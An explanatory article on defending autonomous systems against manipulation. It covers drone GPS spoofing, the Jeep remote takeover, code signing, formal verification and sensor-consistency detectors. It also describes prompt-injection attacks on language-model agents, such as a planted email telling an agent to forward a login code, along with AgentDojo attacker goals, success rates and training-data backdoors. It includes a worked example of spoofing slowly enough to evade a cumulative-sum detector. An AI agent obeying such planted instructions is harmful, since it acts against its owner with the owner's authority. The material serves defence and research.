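# Cyber security measures against the malicious manipulation of autonomous systems

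## What it means to manipulate an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and software agents, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as email, a browser or a command line. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, distinguishes autonomous systems, which make their own decisions and adapt to unplanned changes, from automated systems, which work through a predefined set of tasks. This freedom means that whoever controls an autonomous system's inputs has some control over its actions, and often no human operator is there to correct it in time.

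Manipulating an autonomous system means making it serve an attacker's aim instead of its owner's. Manipulation requires an outsider, so it differs from jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to break its maker's restrictions, and from misbehaviour that nobody prompted.

### The loop and its entry points

Every autonomous system runs a loop. It senses or reads, it decides, it acts, and the action changes what it senses or reads next.

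A delivery drone that navigates by satellite calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals sent by several satellites. Its flight controller compares that position with the planned route and uses the motors to correct any difference. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and many civilian receivers cannot distinguish a genuine signal from a good imitation. An attacker can broadcast imitations, a form of sensor spoofing, that cause the receiver to calculate a false position, for example 200 metres east of the true one. The controller then steers west to get back on the route, and the drone ends up 200 metres west of where it should be while its satellite position shows it on course. The attack does not damage the drone or require a password or access to its software.

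An email agent, for example, can read its owner's inbox, search files and send messages. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. A tool fetches the messages, and the program places their text in the model's input along with the owner's request. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the agent to find a login code and forward it. If the model follows that instruction, it issues one command to search the inbox and another to send a message, and ordinary software carries out both using the owner's account. The owner still receives the summary, so they may notice nothing.

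Hamad and colleagues describe attacks on a car's cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) that make the car detect obstacles that don't exist or miss real ones. They also describe relay attacks on keyless entry, in which thieves unlock a car by forwarding the radio exchange between it and a key several hundred metres away. Encrypting the exchange does not prevent this, because the key and its message are genuine and only the key's apparent distance is false.

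Attackers can also manipulate a system through its communications. The computers inside a car exchange messages over a shared line, the CAN bus, which has no authentication, so an attacker who gains access to it can pose as the engine controller. The radio link that carries the drone's new routes is similarly exposed. Software updates are more dangerous still, because an attacker who passes off a malicious update as genuine controls the decision step itself, in both the drone and the email agent.

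An attacker can also act much earlier, by poisoning the data from which a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a relatively small share of poisoned training data can be enough to create a backdoor, which changes the finished model's behaviour whenever a particular word or phrase appears in the input. The attacker can instead publish a model that already contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can persist after the developers who adopt the model train it further.

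Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, so an attack can persist after the session in which it arrived. *Bad Memory* (2026) borrows a distinction from web security, where attackers insert malicious code into pages that other people's browsers run. Reflected code takes effect only in the request that carries it, while stored code remains on the site and affects later visitors. If an email agent copies a stranger's instruction into its notes, the instruction is stored in this sense, and deleting the original message will not remove it.

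Some of these entry points are much harder for an attacker to use than others. An attacker must get a transmitter within range of the drone to spoof it, and must usually defeat the manufacturer's checks to forge an update, but needs only an email address to send the email agent a message.

### Prompt injection

The attack on the email agent is a prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that a language model reads, so that the model acts on it as if it came from its user or developer. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. He told it to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon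 Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He argued that this was a security flaw, because developers were already building products by combining their own instructions with text from strangers. Within days, people had used the technique to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot threaten the president.

Those were direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text where the system will probably find it, without accessing the system directly. The text can be in a web page that a search retrieves, imported code, an email, or a passage that the user copies and pastes. Text on a page can work even when it is invisible to the human reader. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat feature, then running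 on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They also warned that an agent able to read and send email could spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. Indirect injection is the more serious form for autonomous systems because the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual.

Databases once had what looks like the same flaw, and Willison immediately made the comparison. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a careless program pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. The command's structure is fixed before the text arrives, so the text cannot alter it. Willison hoped for a model with separate slots for instructions and data. One variant of GPT-3 already had two such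 slots, but injections placed in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he judged the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architecture then in use.

A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it does one thing with that sequence, which is to predict the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), identifies this as the difference between the two attacks, because a database handles commands and values differently and a language model does not. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds that SQL has a grammar that lets software tell code from data, that natural language has none, and that developers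 train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers can label which text came from the user and which from a tool, and train a model to give the labels weight. This makes an attack less likely to work, but not impossible, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. Much of the argument in the field is over how much this difference matters in practice. David C is pessimistic. SQL injection attacks peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, despite having a complete fix. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without designing for injection.

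### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described the email agent's predicament long before email agents existed. It tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own home directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

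Hardy diagnosed the problem as a compiler that "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user who ran it and some from the company, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. He argued that checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, because other sensitive files existed and some requests to write in that directory could be legitimate. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use the company's token for the statistics and the user's token for the debugging output, and a user with no token for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

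An email agent is a deputy of this sort. It holds its owner's authority over the mailbox and reads text from strangers. A command to send a message looks the same whoever prompted it, so inspecting the action alone often can't show whether the agent was manipulated. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) takes attackers' goals from a standard test and pairs each with an ordinary task that requires the same action. For example, a stranger's email might prompt the agent to change the account password as part of a theft, but the owner might also want it changed after learning that the old one leaked. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and therefore argues for limits outside the model.

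The drone is manipulated differently. The attacker leaves its orders intact but falsifies the information it uses to carry them out. The email agent can be manipulated this way too. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks for a hotel recommendation and gets the hotel whose listing contains an injection. The agent takes no forbidden action, so a defence that only checks who authorised each action would not block the attack.

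### How researchers measure a defence

Any claim that a defence works depends on a threat model, which states what needs protecting, what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. Narisetty and colleagues define one for agents in which the attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text and knows the system's design, including its defences, but cannot alter the model or the code that enforces the rules. They observe that many disputes about whether a defence works are disputes about the threat model.

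The usual measure is the attack success rate, which means little unless its unit is stated. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests seven wordings of an attack on each of 130 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and counts an attack on a pair as successful if any wording works. If each wording worked on 10% of the pairs, the success rate would be 10% per attempt but between 10% and 70% per pair, depending on how much the successes overlapped. Repeating an attack can also raise the success rate, which matters when an attacker can send 25 emails for free. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The average success rate across five attacker goals was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

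Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces, or suites, filled with invented data. In each run, a user gives an agent a legitimate task, and while doing it the agent comes across text meant to make it carry out an attacker's goal.

| Suite | Example of a user's task | Example of an attacker's goal | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Attacker goals (version 1.2.1) |
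|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker | 40 | 6 | 14 |
| Slack | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Travel | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel | Book the most expensive hotel | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Banking | Pay a bill stored in a file | Send as much money as possible to the attacker | 16 | 9 | 9 |

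Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite gave 629 test cases in 2024. The later counts come from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a page in a British government library of AI tests. The extra Workspace goals explain why *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Ordinary code scores each run by checking whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. The designers avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They also record how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack under way, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero.

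A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. AgentDojo permits both kinds of test, and *SecPO* (2026), which describes a method of training models to resist injection, runs them separately. Static tests are easier to run and to compare across systems, but a low score may only mean that the attack was weak. In one of Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, a stock attack succeeded in 45.8% of test cases, but in only 23.2% when it used the wrong name for the user. When CAISI had specialists write attacks for the model under test, success on Workspace tasks rose from 11% to 81%. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers measured resistance to a known set of attacks and mistook the result for resistance to attackers.

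AgentDojo has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found test cases in which the planted text replaces information that the task needs, such as the contents of the bill to be paid, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot complete the task correctly. *Bad Memory* points out that each run covers a single session, so the benchmark does not test attacks through stored memory. *AgentDyn* (2026) keeps the same structure but adds longer tasks in which the agent must revise its plan. AgentDojo's environment consists entirely of text and software tools, so a score on it does not show whether the drone is safe.

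### Layers, and five approaches

No single measure covers every entry point, so engineers combine several. This layering of separate security measures is called defence in depth, and it means that an attack can fail even if it gets past one layer. If two layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if both miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Vassilev and colleagues raise this concern about using language models to screen the inputs and outputs of other language models, since the two may fail together.

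The layers of defence come from five approaches. Automotive security researchers such as Hamad and colleagues want to authenticate messages and verify software and its origin, to keep attackers out of the system's own components. Engineers of drones and vehicles favour checking each sensor against the others and against what is physically possible, which could expose a satellite position that disagrees with the drone's measured motion. Language model companies and vendors of security filters put much of their effort into training models to ignore planted instructions and into screening what the models read. The NCSC, Narisetty and colleagues, and several AgentDojo researchers prefer rules in ordinary code outside the model that limit what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. Government security bodies also advise owners to assume that some attacks will succeed, and so to give the system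 less autonomy, monitor it closely, and not use it where they could not tolerate the remaining risk.

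## Securing the software, communications and supply chain

Autonomous systems are computers, and most ways of breaking into a computer do not involve spoofed sensors or planted instructions. Miller (2019) drew this conclusion in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, after he and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep from his living room. He argued that carmakers need no fundamentally new ideas. They can treat a vehicle as a small network of computers and protect it as companies already protect their office networks, by exposing fewer entry points, verifying the code that runs, separating networks and looking for anomalies.

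There are good reasons to put this work first. Someone who can run their own code on a drone already controls the decision step, so they have no need to imitate satellite signals. They can also switch off other defences, because the programs that compare sensors or enforce an action policy (rules in ordinary code on what the system may do) run on the same machine. Software attacks also spread further. A spoofer must get a transmitter near each drone, whereas Miller could have reached any of 1.4 million vehicles across the United States. Ordinary bugs are also plentiful. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), from DARPA, the US military's research agency, links roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in a standard public catalogue to parsing, the step that converts outside input into a form a program can use.

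Established measures also give definite results. A signature check shows whether a signature is valid, whereas a model that screens emails for malicious instructions can only estimate whether an email contains them.

### Checking code and messages

Several of these measures depend on digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. To sign a program, the manufacturer computes its hash and combines it with a private key. Nobody else holds this key, so nobody else can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

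Secure boot applies this check each time the machine starts. The drone's processor holds the manufacturer's public key and a small program in read-only memory. At power-up, that program checks the signature on the bootloader and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the flight software. An attacker who alters any of these programs cannot sign the altered version, so the drone does not run it. Secure boot does not prevent an attacker from exploiting a bug in genuine software while it runs.

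The drone verifies the signature on a software update before installing it. It must also reject genuine versions that are out of date, or an attacker could reinstall an old release with a known flaw. The drone therefore stores its current version number and accepts only higher ones.

Radio commands are short and frequent, and a message authentication code (MAC) is a cheaper way to check them. The ground station and the drone share a secret key, K. For each command m, the station takes the next value n of a counter and computes a tag:

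t = MAC(K, n, m)

It transmits n, m and t together. The drone recomputes the tag from the n and m it received, and obeys only if the two tags match and n is higher than the last counter it accepted.

Suppose the drone has just accepted command 42, "fly to point B". To change B to C in transit, an attacker would have needed a new tag, which requires the key K. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2^128 chance of success, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38. If the attacker records command 42 and retransmits it an hour later, the tag is still correct, but the drone rejects the command because its counter is too low. If the drone checked only the MAC, it would accept the replay.

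Anyone can still read an authenticated, numbered command unless the station also encrypts it. The counter does not prove that a command is recent, either. If an attacker jams the link so that command 43 never reaches the drone, but records it, the recording stays valid until the drone accepts command 43 or a later one. An expiry time in each message closes this gap, provided the drone's clock is right.

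Nothing in a message can prevent jamming. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assumed that an attacker could always jam the radio or overwhelm the receiver, so they required their aircraft to follow a set procedure when the link fails. They also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one to crash, because they did not want to limit in advance what a military operator may do. If an attacker takes over that user's identity, they wrote, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

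Attackers who get inside the machine can also obtain or replace its cryptographic keys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes an attack on an unprotected quadcopter in which the attackers entered through the camera, overwrote the keys for the command link and flew the aircraft to their own base. The link's cryptography did not prevent this because the camera's software could reach the keys.

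Network separation puts the parts that outsiders can reach on one network and the parts that move the machine on another, with a gateway between them that forwards only permitted kinds of message. A car's entertainment screen might receive the current speed but be unable to send a steering command. The gateway also runs software, so it needs the same protection against unsigned code as everything else.

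### The Jeep takeover

In 2010, university researchers showed that messages on a car's CAN bus could stop the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker would need physical access to the car. The same researchers achieved remote access a year later but did not publish the details or name the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to settle whether an attacker needs physical access, using a 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

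The researchers started with the head unit, the dashboard computer for radio and navigation, which had a cellular connection. *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing report on the case by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, states that one communications port was open unintentionally. A service behind that port let the researchers run their own code on the head unit. They could not yet send messages to the brakes or steering, because a separate chip sat between the head unit's main processor and the car's two CAN networks. But the chip accepted new software without verifying it, so they reprogrammed it to send any message they liked. There was no further barrier between the chip and the controls.

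The most dangerous commands in the 2015 paper worked only at low speed, because many of the car's control units ignore diagnostic messages above about 5 to 10 miles per hour. Miller reports that the pair could control steering and braking at higher speeds after further research.

Some of the Jeep's internal messages carried a counter and a checksum. These resemble the protection on the drone's link, except that the checksum uses no secret key. It is meant to catch accidental errors, and anyone who knows the formula can compute a correct checksum for a forged message. Valasek and Miller recovered the formula from the software of one of the car's components.

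Miller later singled out code signing as the missing measure. He doubts that he and Valasek would have continued past the head unit if the chip had verified its software. This is one attacker's recollection, but it is direct evidence of when an attack would have taken too much effort.

The researchers had told Fiat Chrysler about the vulnerable service in October 2014 and about the chip in March 2015. The company released a software update on 16 July 2015. According to FCA US, the updated radio no longer accepted commands from outside by default. *Wired* magazine published the story on 21 July, and the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles two days later. The cellular carrier also blocked remote access to the port, on 22 July according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* and on 24 July according to the researchers.

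The block mattered because the update reached cars slowly. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about a quarter of the vehicles still lacked the remedy in April 2016, and that the share with it did not reach 98.6% until the July 2017 report. NHTSA examined 30 complaints and field reports in which owners suspected hacking, 26 of them submitted after the *Wired* article, and confirmed none.

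Fiat Chrysler added a gateway to its cars that checks who is sending diagnostic commands. Vehicle Service Pros' *Having trouble communicating with certain 2018 vehicles?* (2018), a trade article, reports that about half of the company's 2018 models and nearly 90% of its 2019 vehicles have it. A mechanic without authorisation can read fault codes but cannot clear them or reprogram a component. Independent garages were worried about these limits, but FCA US's *Security Gateway Module FAQ* (2024) says the gateway does not prevent them from servicing the cars. Tesla added code signing to its own gateway after researchers at Keen Security Lab in China reprogrammed it.

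The wider industry moved in the same direction, though unevenly. Galois' *Vehicle E/E Architectures*, a summary of NHTSA-funded research, compares 23 models from between 2010 and 2020. Cars gained many more components, but the average number on each shared line fell, so a compromised component was directly connected to fewer others. In Ford's 2011 F-150 pickup, Galois found several possible routes from the cellular unit to the power steering. The 2015 model had a central gateway that blocked them, but in the 2021 hybrid, one module connects two networks directly and bypasses the gateway, perhaps for reasons of cost or performance.

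Galois used public wiring diagrams to identify possible attack routes, but nobody demonstrated an attack along them. It also assumed that central gateways are secure, but the chip that served as a gateway in the Jeep was not. Outsiders still have few ways to check, and Miller complained that carmakers do not publish which of their components require signed code.

### Proof in place of testing

Signing keeps out foreign code but doesn't remove bugs from the genuine code, which formal verification addresses. Engineers specify exactly what a program should do, then write a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, not just the inputs someone thought to test. A computer checks the proof.

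DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme applied the method to a hobbyist's quadcopter and to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and handles the camera, ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, far too much to verify completely. The engineers therefore concentrated the proofs where they mattered most. They installed seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of C. A microkernel is the minimal core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices.

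The seL4 kernel uses Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, so a program can access an object only if it holds a capability for it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes proofs that, under a suitable access policy, no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it or change data that the policy does not let it change. This holds whatever code the component runs, including an attacker's.

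Boeing's engineers used that guarantee to rebuild the helicopter's software in stages:

1. They moved the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split it into several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the parts for communication, cryptography and mission management in a safer programming language, and left the camera on ordinary Linux.
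4. They analysed what an attacker in each part could reach.

In the quadcopter's version of this design, a single small component checks every command and is the only route from the outside world to the flight computer. To be sure that only authenticated commands get through, one has to trust the kernel, its configuration and that component, but not the camera, the Wi-Fi or Linux.

DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers to test the rebuilt helicopter. The team had compromised the original within an hour. Fisher, the programme's founding manager, records in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team had the documentation and source code and took part in design meetings. The team spent six weeks trying to get into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The engineers then gave them full administrative control of the camera's partition, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The team could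 not get out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter. In February 2017 the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot aboard, who never touched the controls. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

This is stronger evidence than most tests of defences provide, because the attackers knew the full design and could adapt to it. However, it comes from one programme, two aircraft and a limited time. DARPA claims in its summary that such a proof "implies someone cannot hack it", which goes further than the results. The red team, in a report quoted by Cofer and colleagues, described the vehicles only as "resilient against most forms of attack". The helicopter's flight computer also kept a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer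 shielded it from outside contact.

Every proof also has premises, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- The hardware works as its manual describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. People have reviewed these lines, but the current proof does not cover them.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor, are absent or behave properly. A malicious one could overwrite the kernel.
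- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can escape. The developers know that it doesn't, since it omits timing: a program may learn something from how long another takes.

The list is an advantage of the method because a reviewer can concentrate on a few named points instead of the thousands of verified lines. But the proofs concern the kernel and its configuration, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument from there to the security of the whole helicopter remains informal. It adds that the approach yields less when a property depends on large trusted components. A neural network that chooses the route seems to be such a component, because the kernel can confine it but cannot show that its choices are good.

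The method's difficulty has kept it rare. DARPA acknowledges that it demands expertise few programmers have, and that its tools are less polished than ordinary programming tools. An easier compromise is to run old software unmodified inside a verified partition. In 2025 Collins Aerospace did this with software that coordinates several surveillance drones, though so far only in simulation with real hardware in the loop.

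### Robots on sale

Commercial machines can lack basic protections. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in walking robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. The robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. Every robot encrypted this exchange with the same built-in key, so anyone who extracted the key once could get past this protection on all of them. A second flaw, in how the robots handled the settings, then gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control. A compromised robot could also attack others nearby.

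If each robot had used a different key, an attacker who extracted one could not have used it on the others, and strict parsing would have dealt with the second flaw. Both measures are decades old, so the case supports Miller's view that manufacturers mostly need to apply what they already know. It also shows that knowing a system is encrypted is of little use without knowing who holds the key.

Drones have a comparable problem in MAVLink, a widely used protocol for sending them commands. Even if a drone's components are isolated, the commands they receive may not be trustworthy. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) examines MAVLink's security flaws and describes an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone.

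### Signed models and poisoned data

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a developer can sign it like any other file. The developer hashes the weights and configuration files and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, the user recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list to detect any file substituted in transit. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) extends this check to a machine in operation. Its small test car periodically hashes its vision software files, including the model's weights, and the system is designed to switch to a trusted backup if they have changed.

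These checks begin when the model is finished. If an attacker has already planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the developer signs a model that contains it.

Implanting a backdoor takes only a small amount of poisoned data. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not implant the backdoor reliably, but 250 did at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the text.

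Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, adding more clean text gives little protection, and almost anyone could produce 250 web pages. However, the backdoor in the experiment made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to teach. A backdoor that makes an agent forward private files might need more documents. Nobody yet knows whether the result holds for much larger models. The attacker would also have to get the pages past any selection the developer applies to the training data.

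Provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, lets developers leave out sources that strangers can edit freely. If they later discover that a source contained poison, they can also find everything they took from it and retrain. But developers cannot tell from provenance alone which pages are poisoned, and a model trained on much of the public web has millions of sources that nobody has vetted. Provenance is more practical when developers adapt a finished model to a task using a smaller, selected dataset, such as a drone maker's own flight footage.

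Every signature has the same gap. A valid signature shows that whoever holds a certain key approved these exact bytes, but not what the bytes do. The signer may be dishonest, or may be unaware of a backdoor, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal because they don't contain the trigger. An attacker who obtains a private key can also sign malicious data and make it look genuine, as Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*. A trusted channel can fail in much the same way, as happened in 2026 when LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to language models, was compromised. Signatures still provide accountability and a means of recall, because when someone finds a bad model or library, its users can tell whether they have that exact version and who released it.

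### False inputs to intact software

Imitation satellite signals can still push a delivery drone off its route even if it starts only signed code, checks a message authentication code and a counter on every command, and runs on a verified kernel. The flight software processes the false signals exactly as its specification requires. Higgins and colleagues explain that such attacks bypass authentication and encryption because they act on the physical signal, before there is any data to protect. Tsai and colleagues call traditional security techniques foundational but often insufficient for autonomous vehicles.

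A version of this limit appeared in HACMS. Its red team, confined to the camera's partition, could still send false data to the mission management software. That software validated the data it received, but a validity check can reject only malformed or implausible data.

These measures protect an email agent less well. Even if its program is genuine, its model is signed and its connection to the mail server is encrypted, it can receive a message with a planted instruction, and that message can really come from the address it claims. HACMS engineers could verify a parser that rejects any malformed command, but a stranger's email is well-formed English and passes every check on the way to the model.

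## Checking sensors against each other and against physics

A machine often cannot verify where a physical signal came from, but it can check whether the signal is consistent with its other sensor readings and with how the machine can physically move. Many drone and vehicle engineers therefore believe that no machine should rely on a single sensor.

The main reason to check sensors against each other and against physics is that it makes an attack harder. An attacker can imitate satellite signals with one transmitter. If the drone also measures its own acceleration and tracks the ground with a camera, the attacker has to falsify the satellite signals, the motion readings and the camera images at the same time, and keep them consistent. The drone's weight and motor power, which the attacker can't change, also limit how fast it can move, so a reading that shows it jumping 50 metres in a tenth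 of a second must be false. This check needs no list of known attacks, and it also catches ordinary faults. Much of the equipment is already on board to compensate when satellite reception degrades near tall buildings or lidar degrades in fog.

### How attackers deceive sensors

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin took control of a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was using GPS to hover. The researchers broadcast imitation GPS signals from more than half a kilometre away, matching the genuine ones but making them slightly stronger. Once the receiver had locked on to the imitations, the researchers altered the signals so that the drone's calculated height increased. The autopilot lowered the drone to correct the apparent error, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground.

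Researchers have since spoofed phones, yachts and Tesla cars. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards, and puts the price of a basic spoofer at a few hundred dollars. Jamming only blocks the signal, but it can also bring drones down. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) mentions a drone show in Hong Kong where jamming crashed 46 drones.

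A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. An attacker can fake or hide an obstacle by sending pulses timed to look like echoes. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) find that such attacks are hardest at close range, where a real object returns a dense set of points. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses and mark them to recognise their own echoes. Stickers and projected images can make a camera's recognition software misidentify or miss an object. Attackers usually prepare these patterns in advance, and the patterns work less reliably as the car moves and the light changes.

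Even sensors that measure a machine's own motion can be vulnerable. Many drones detect rotation with tiny vibrating structures, and sound close to their resonant frequency can shake them enough to produce false readings. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies many such cases, in which a sensor responds to a kind of signal it was not designed to measure. Some flight controllers carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so that one tone is less likely to disturb them all.

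### Authenticated satellite signals

The most direct remedy for satellite spoofing would be a signal that attackers cannot forge. Military GPS receivers use encrypted signals, but the civilian GPS signals that most drones use have no authentication. Europe's Galileo system has offered authentication to civilian users since July 2025. Each satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short tag, called a message authentication code, and releases the key for that tag later. The receiver stores the data until the key arrives, then recomputes the tag to check that it matches. An attacker can read the key too, but by then the receiver no longer accepts new messages tagged with it. The receiver needs a reasonably accurate clock of its own to know which keys have expired.

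Galileo's authentication tags protect the contents of a message, such as the satellite's orbit, but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can therefore still produce a false position by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a slight delay. Authentication rules out simple forgeries, but there is still reason to check the receiver's calculated position against another source.

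Tsai and colleagues note that redundant sensors of the same type help against random failures but not against an attacker who targets that type. Three satellite receivers on one drone, for example, will all pick up the same fake signal. They can still help if the software compares their positions closely, because a single transmitter tends to give every receiver the same position, whereas genuine signals give slightly different ones. A different type of sensor, or a prediction of where the drone should be, provides a more independent check.

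### Residuals and the running total

The software uses a physical model to calculate where the drone should be at the next reading, based on its last position and speed and the commands sent to its motors. The residual is the reading minus this predicted position. If the model puts the drone 1 metre east of its last position and the receiver puts it 3 metres east, the residual is 2 metres.

A residual is almost never zero, since receivers are noisy and wind pushes the drone about. An alarm on every sizeable residual would go off constantly. A cumulative-sum detector instead keeps a running total:

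S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

Here r(k) is the residual at reading k, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. Residuals larger than b raise the total and smaller ones lower it, though never below zero. Suppose b is 0.5 m, the total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5 m. A constant residual of 1 m adds 0.5 m at each reading, so the total reaches 5 m at reading 10 and sets off the alarm at reading 11, when it reaches 5.5 m. A constant residual of 0.4 m would lower the total by 0.1 m at each reading, so the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds.

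The obvious response is to lower the allowance:

| Constant error | Alarm with b = 0.5 m | Alarm with b = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Never | Step 51 |
| 0.6 m | Step 51 | Step 17 |
| 1 m | Step 11 | Step 8 |
| 10 m | Step 1 | Step 1 |

The lower allowance detects the 0.4 m error, but it also lets normal noise trigger false alarms. If a receiver's normal errors average 0.4 m in size, the total will climb by about 0.1 m per reading and raise a false alarm about every 50 readings, or every five seconds at ten readings a second. Stopping a car in traffic on a false alarm is itself dangerous. Raising the alarm level instead of the allowance delays both false and real alarms.

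A 0.4 m error can grow because navigation software keeps correcting its estimate with fresh readings, to stop small errors in its model from adding up. If the prediction came from the model alone, the attacker could never hold the reading more than 0.5 m away from it without eventually triggering the alarm. But suppose the software moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each reading. An attacker who can keep the reading 0.4 m ahead of the prediction then shifts the estimate by 4 cm each time. At ten readings a second, the error reaches 24 m after a minute without raising the total above zero.

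This calculation assumes that no other sensor corrects the estimate and that the attacker can track the drone's estimate closely. The detector is still useful because it rules out sudden jumps and forces the attacker to act slowly enough for something else to expose the error.

### Detectors and recovery

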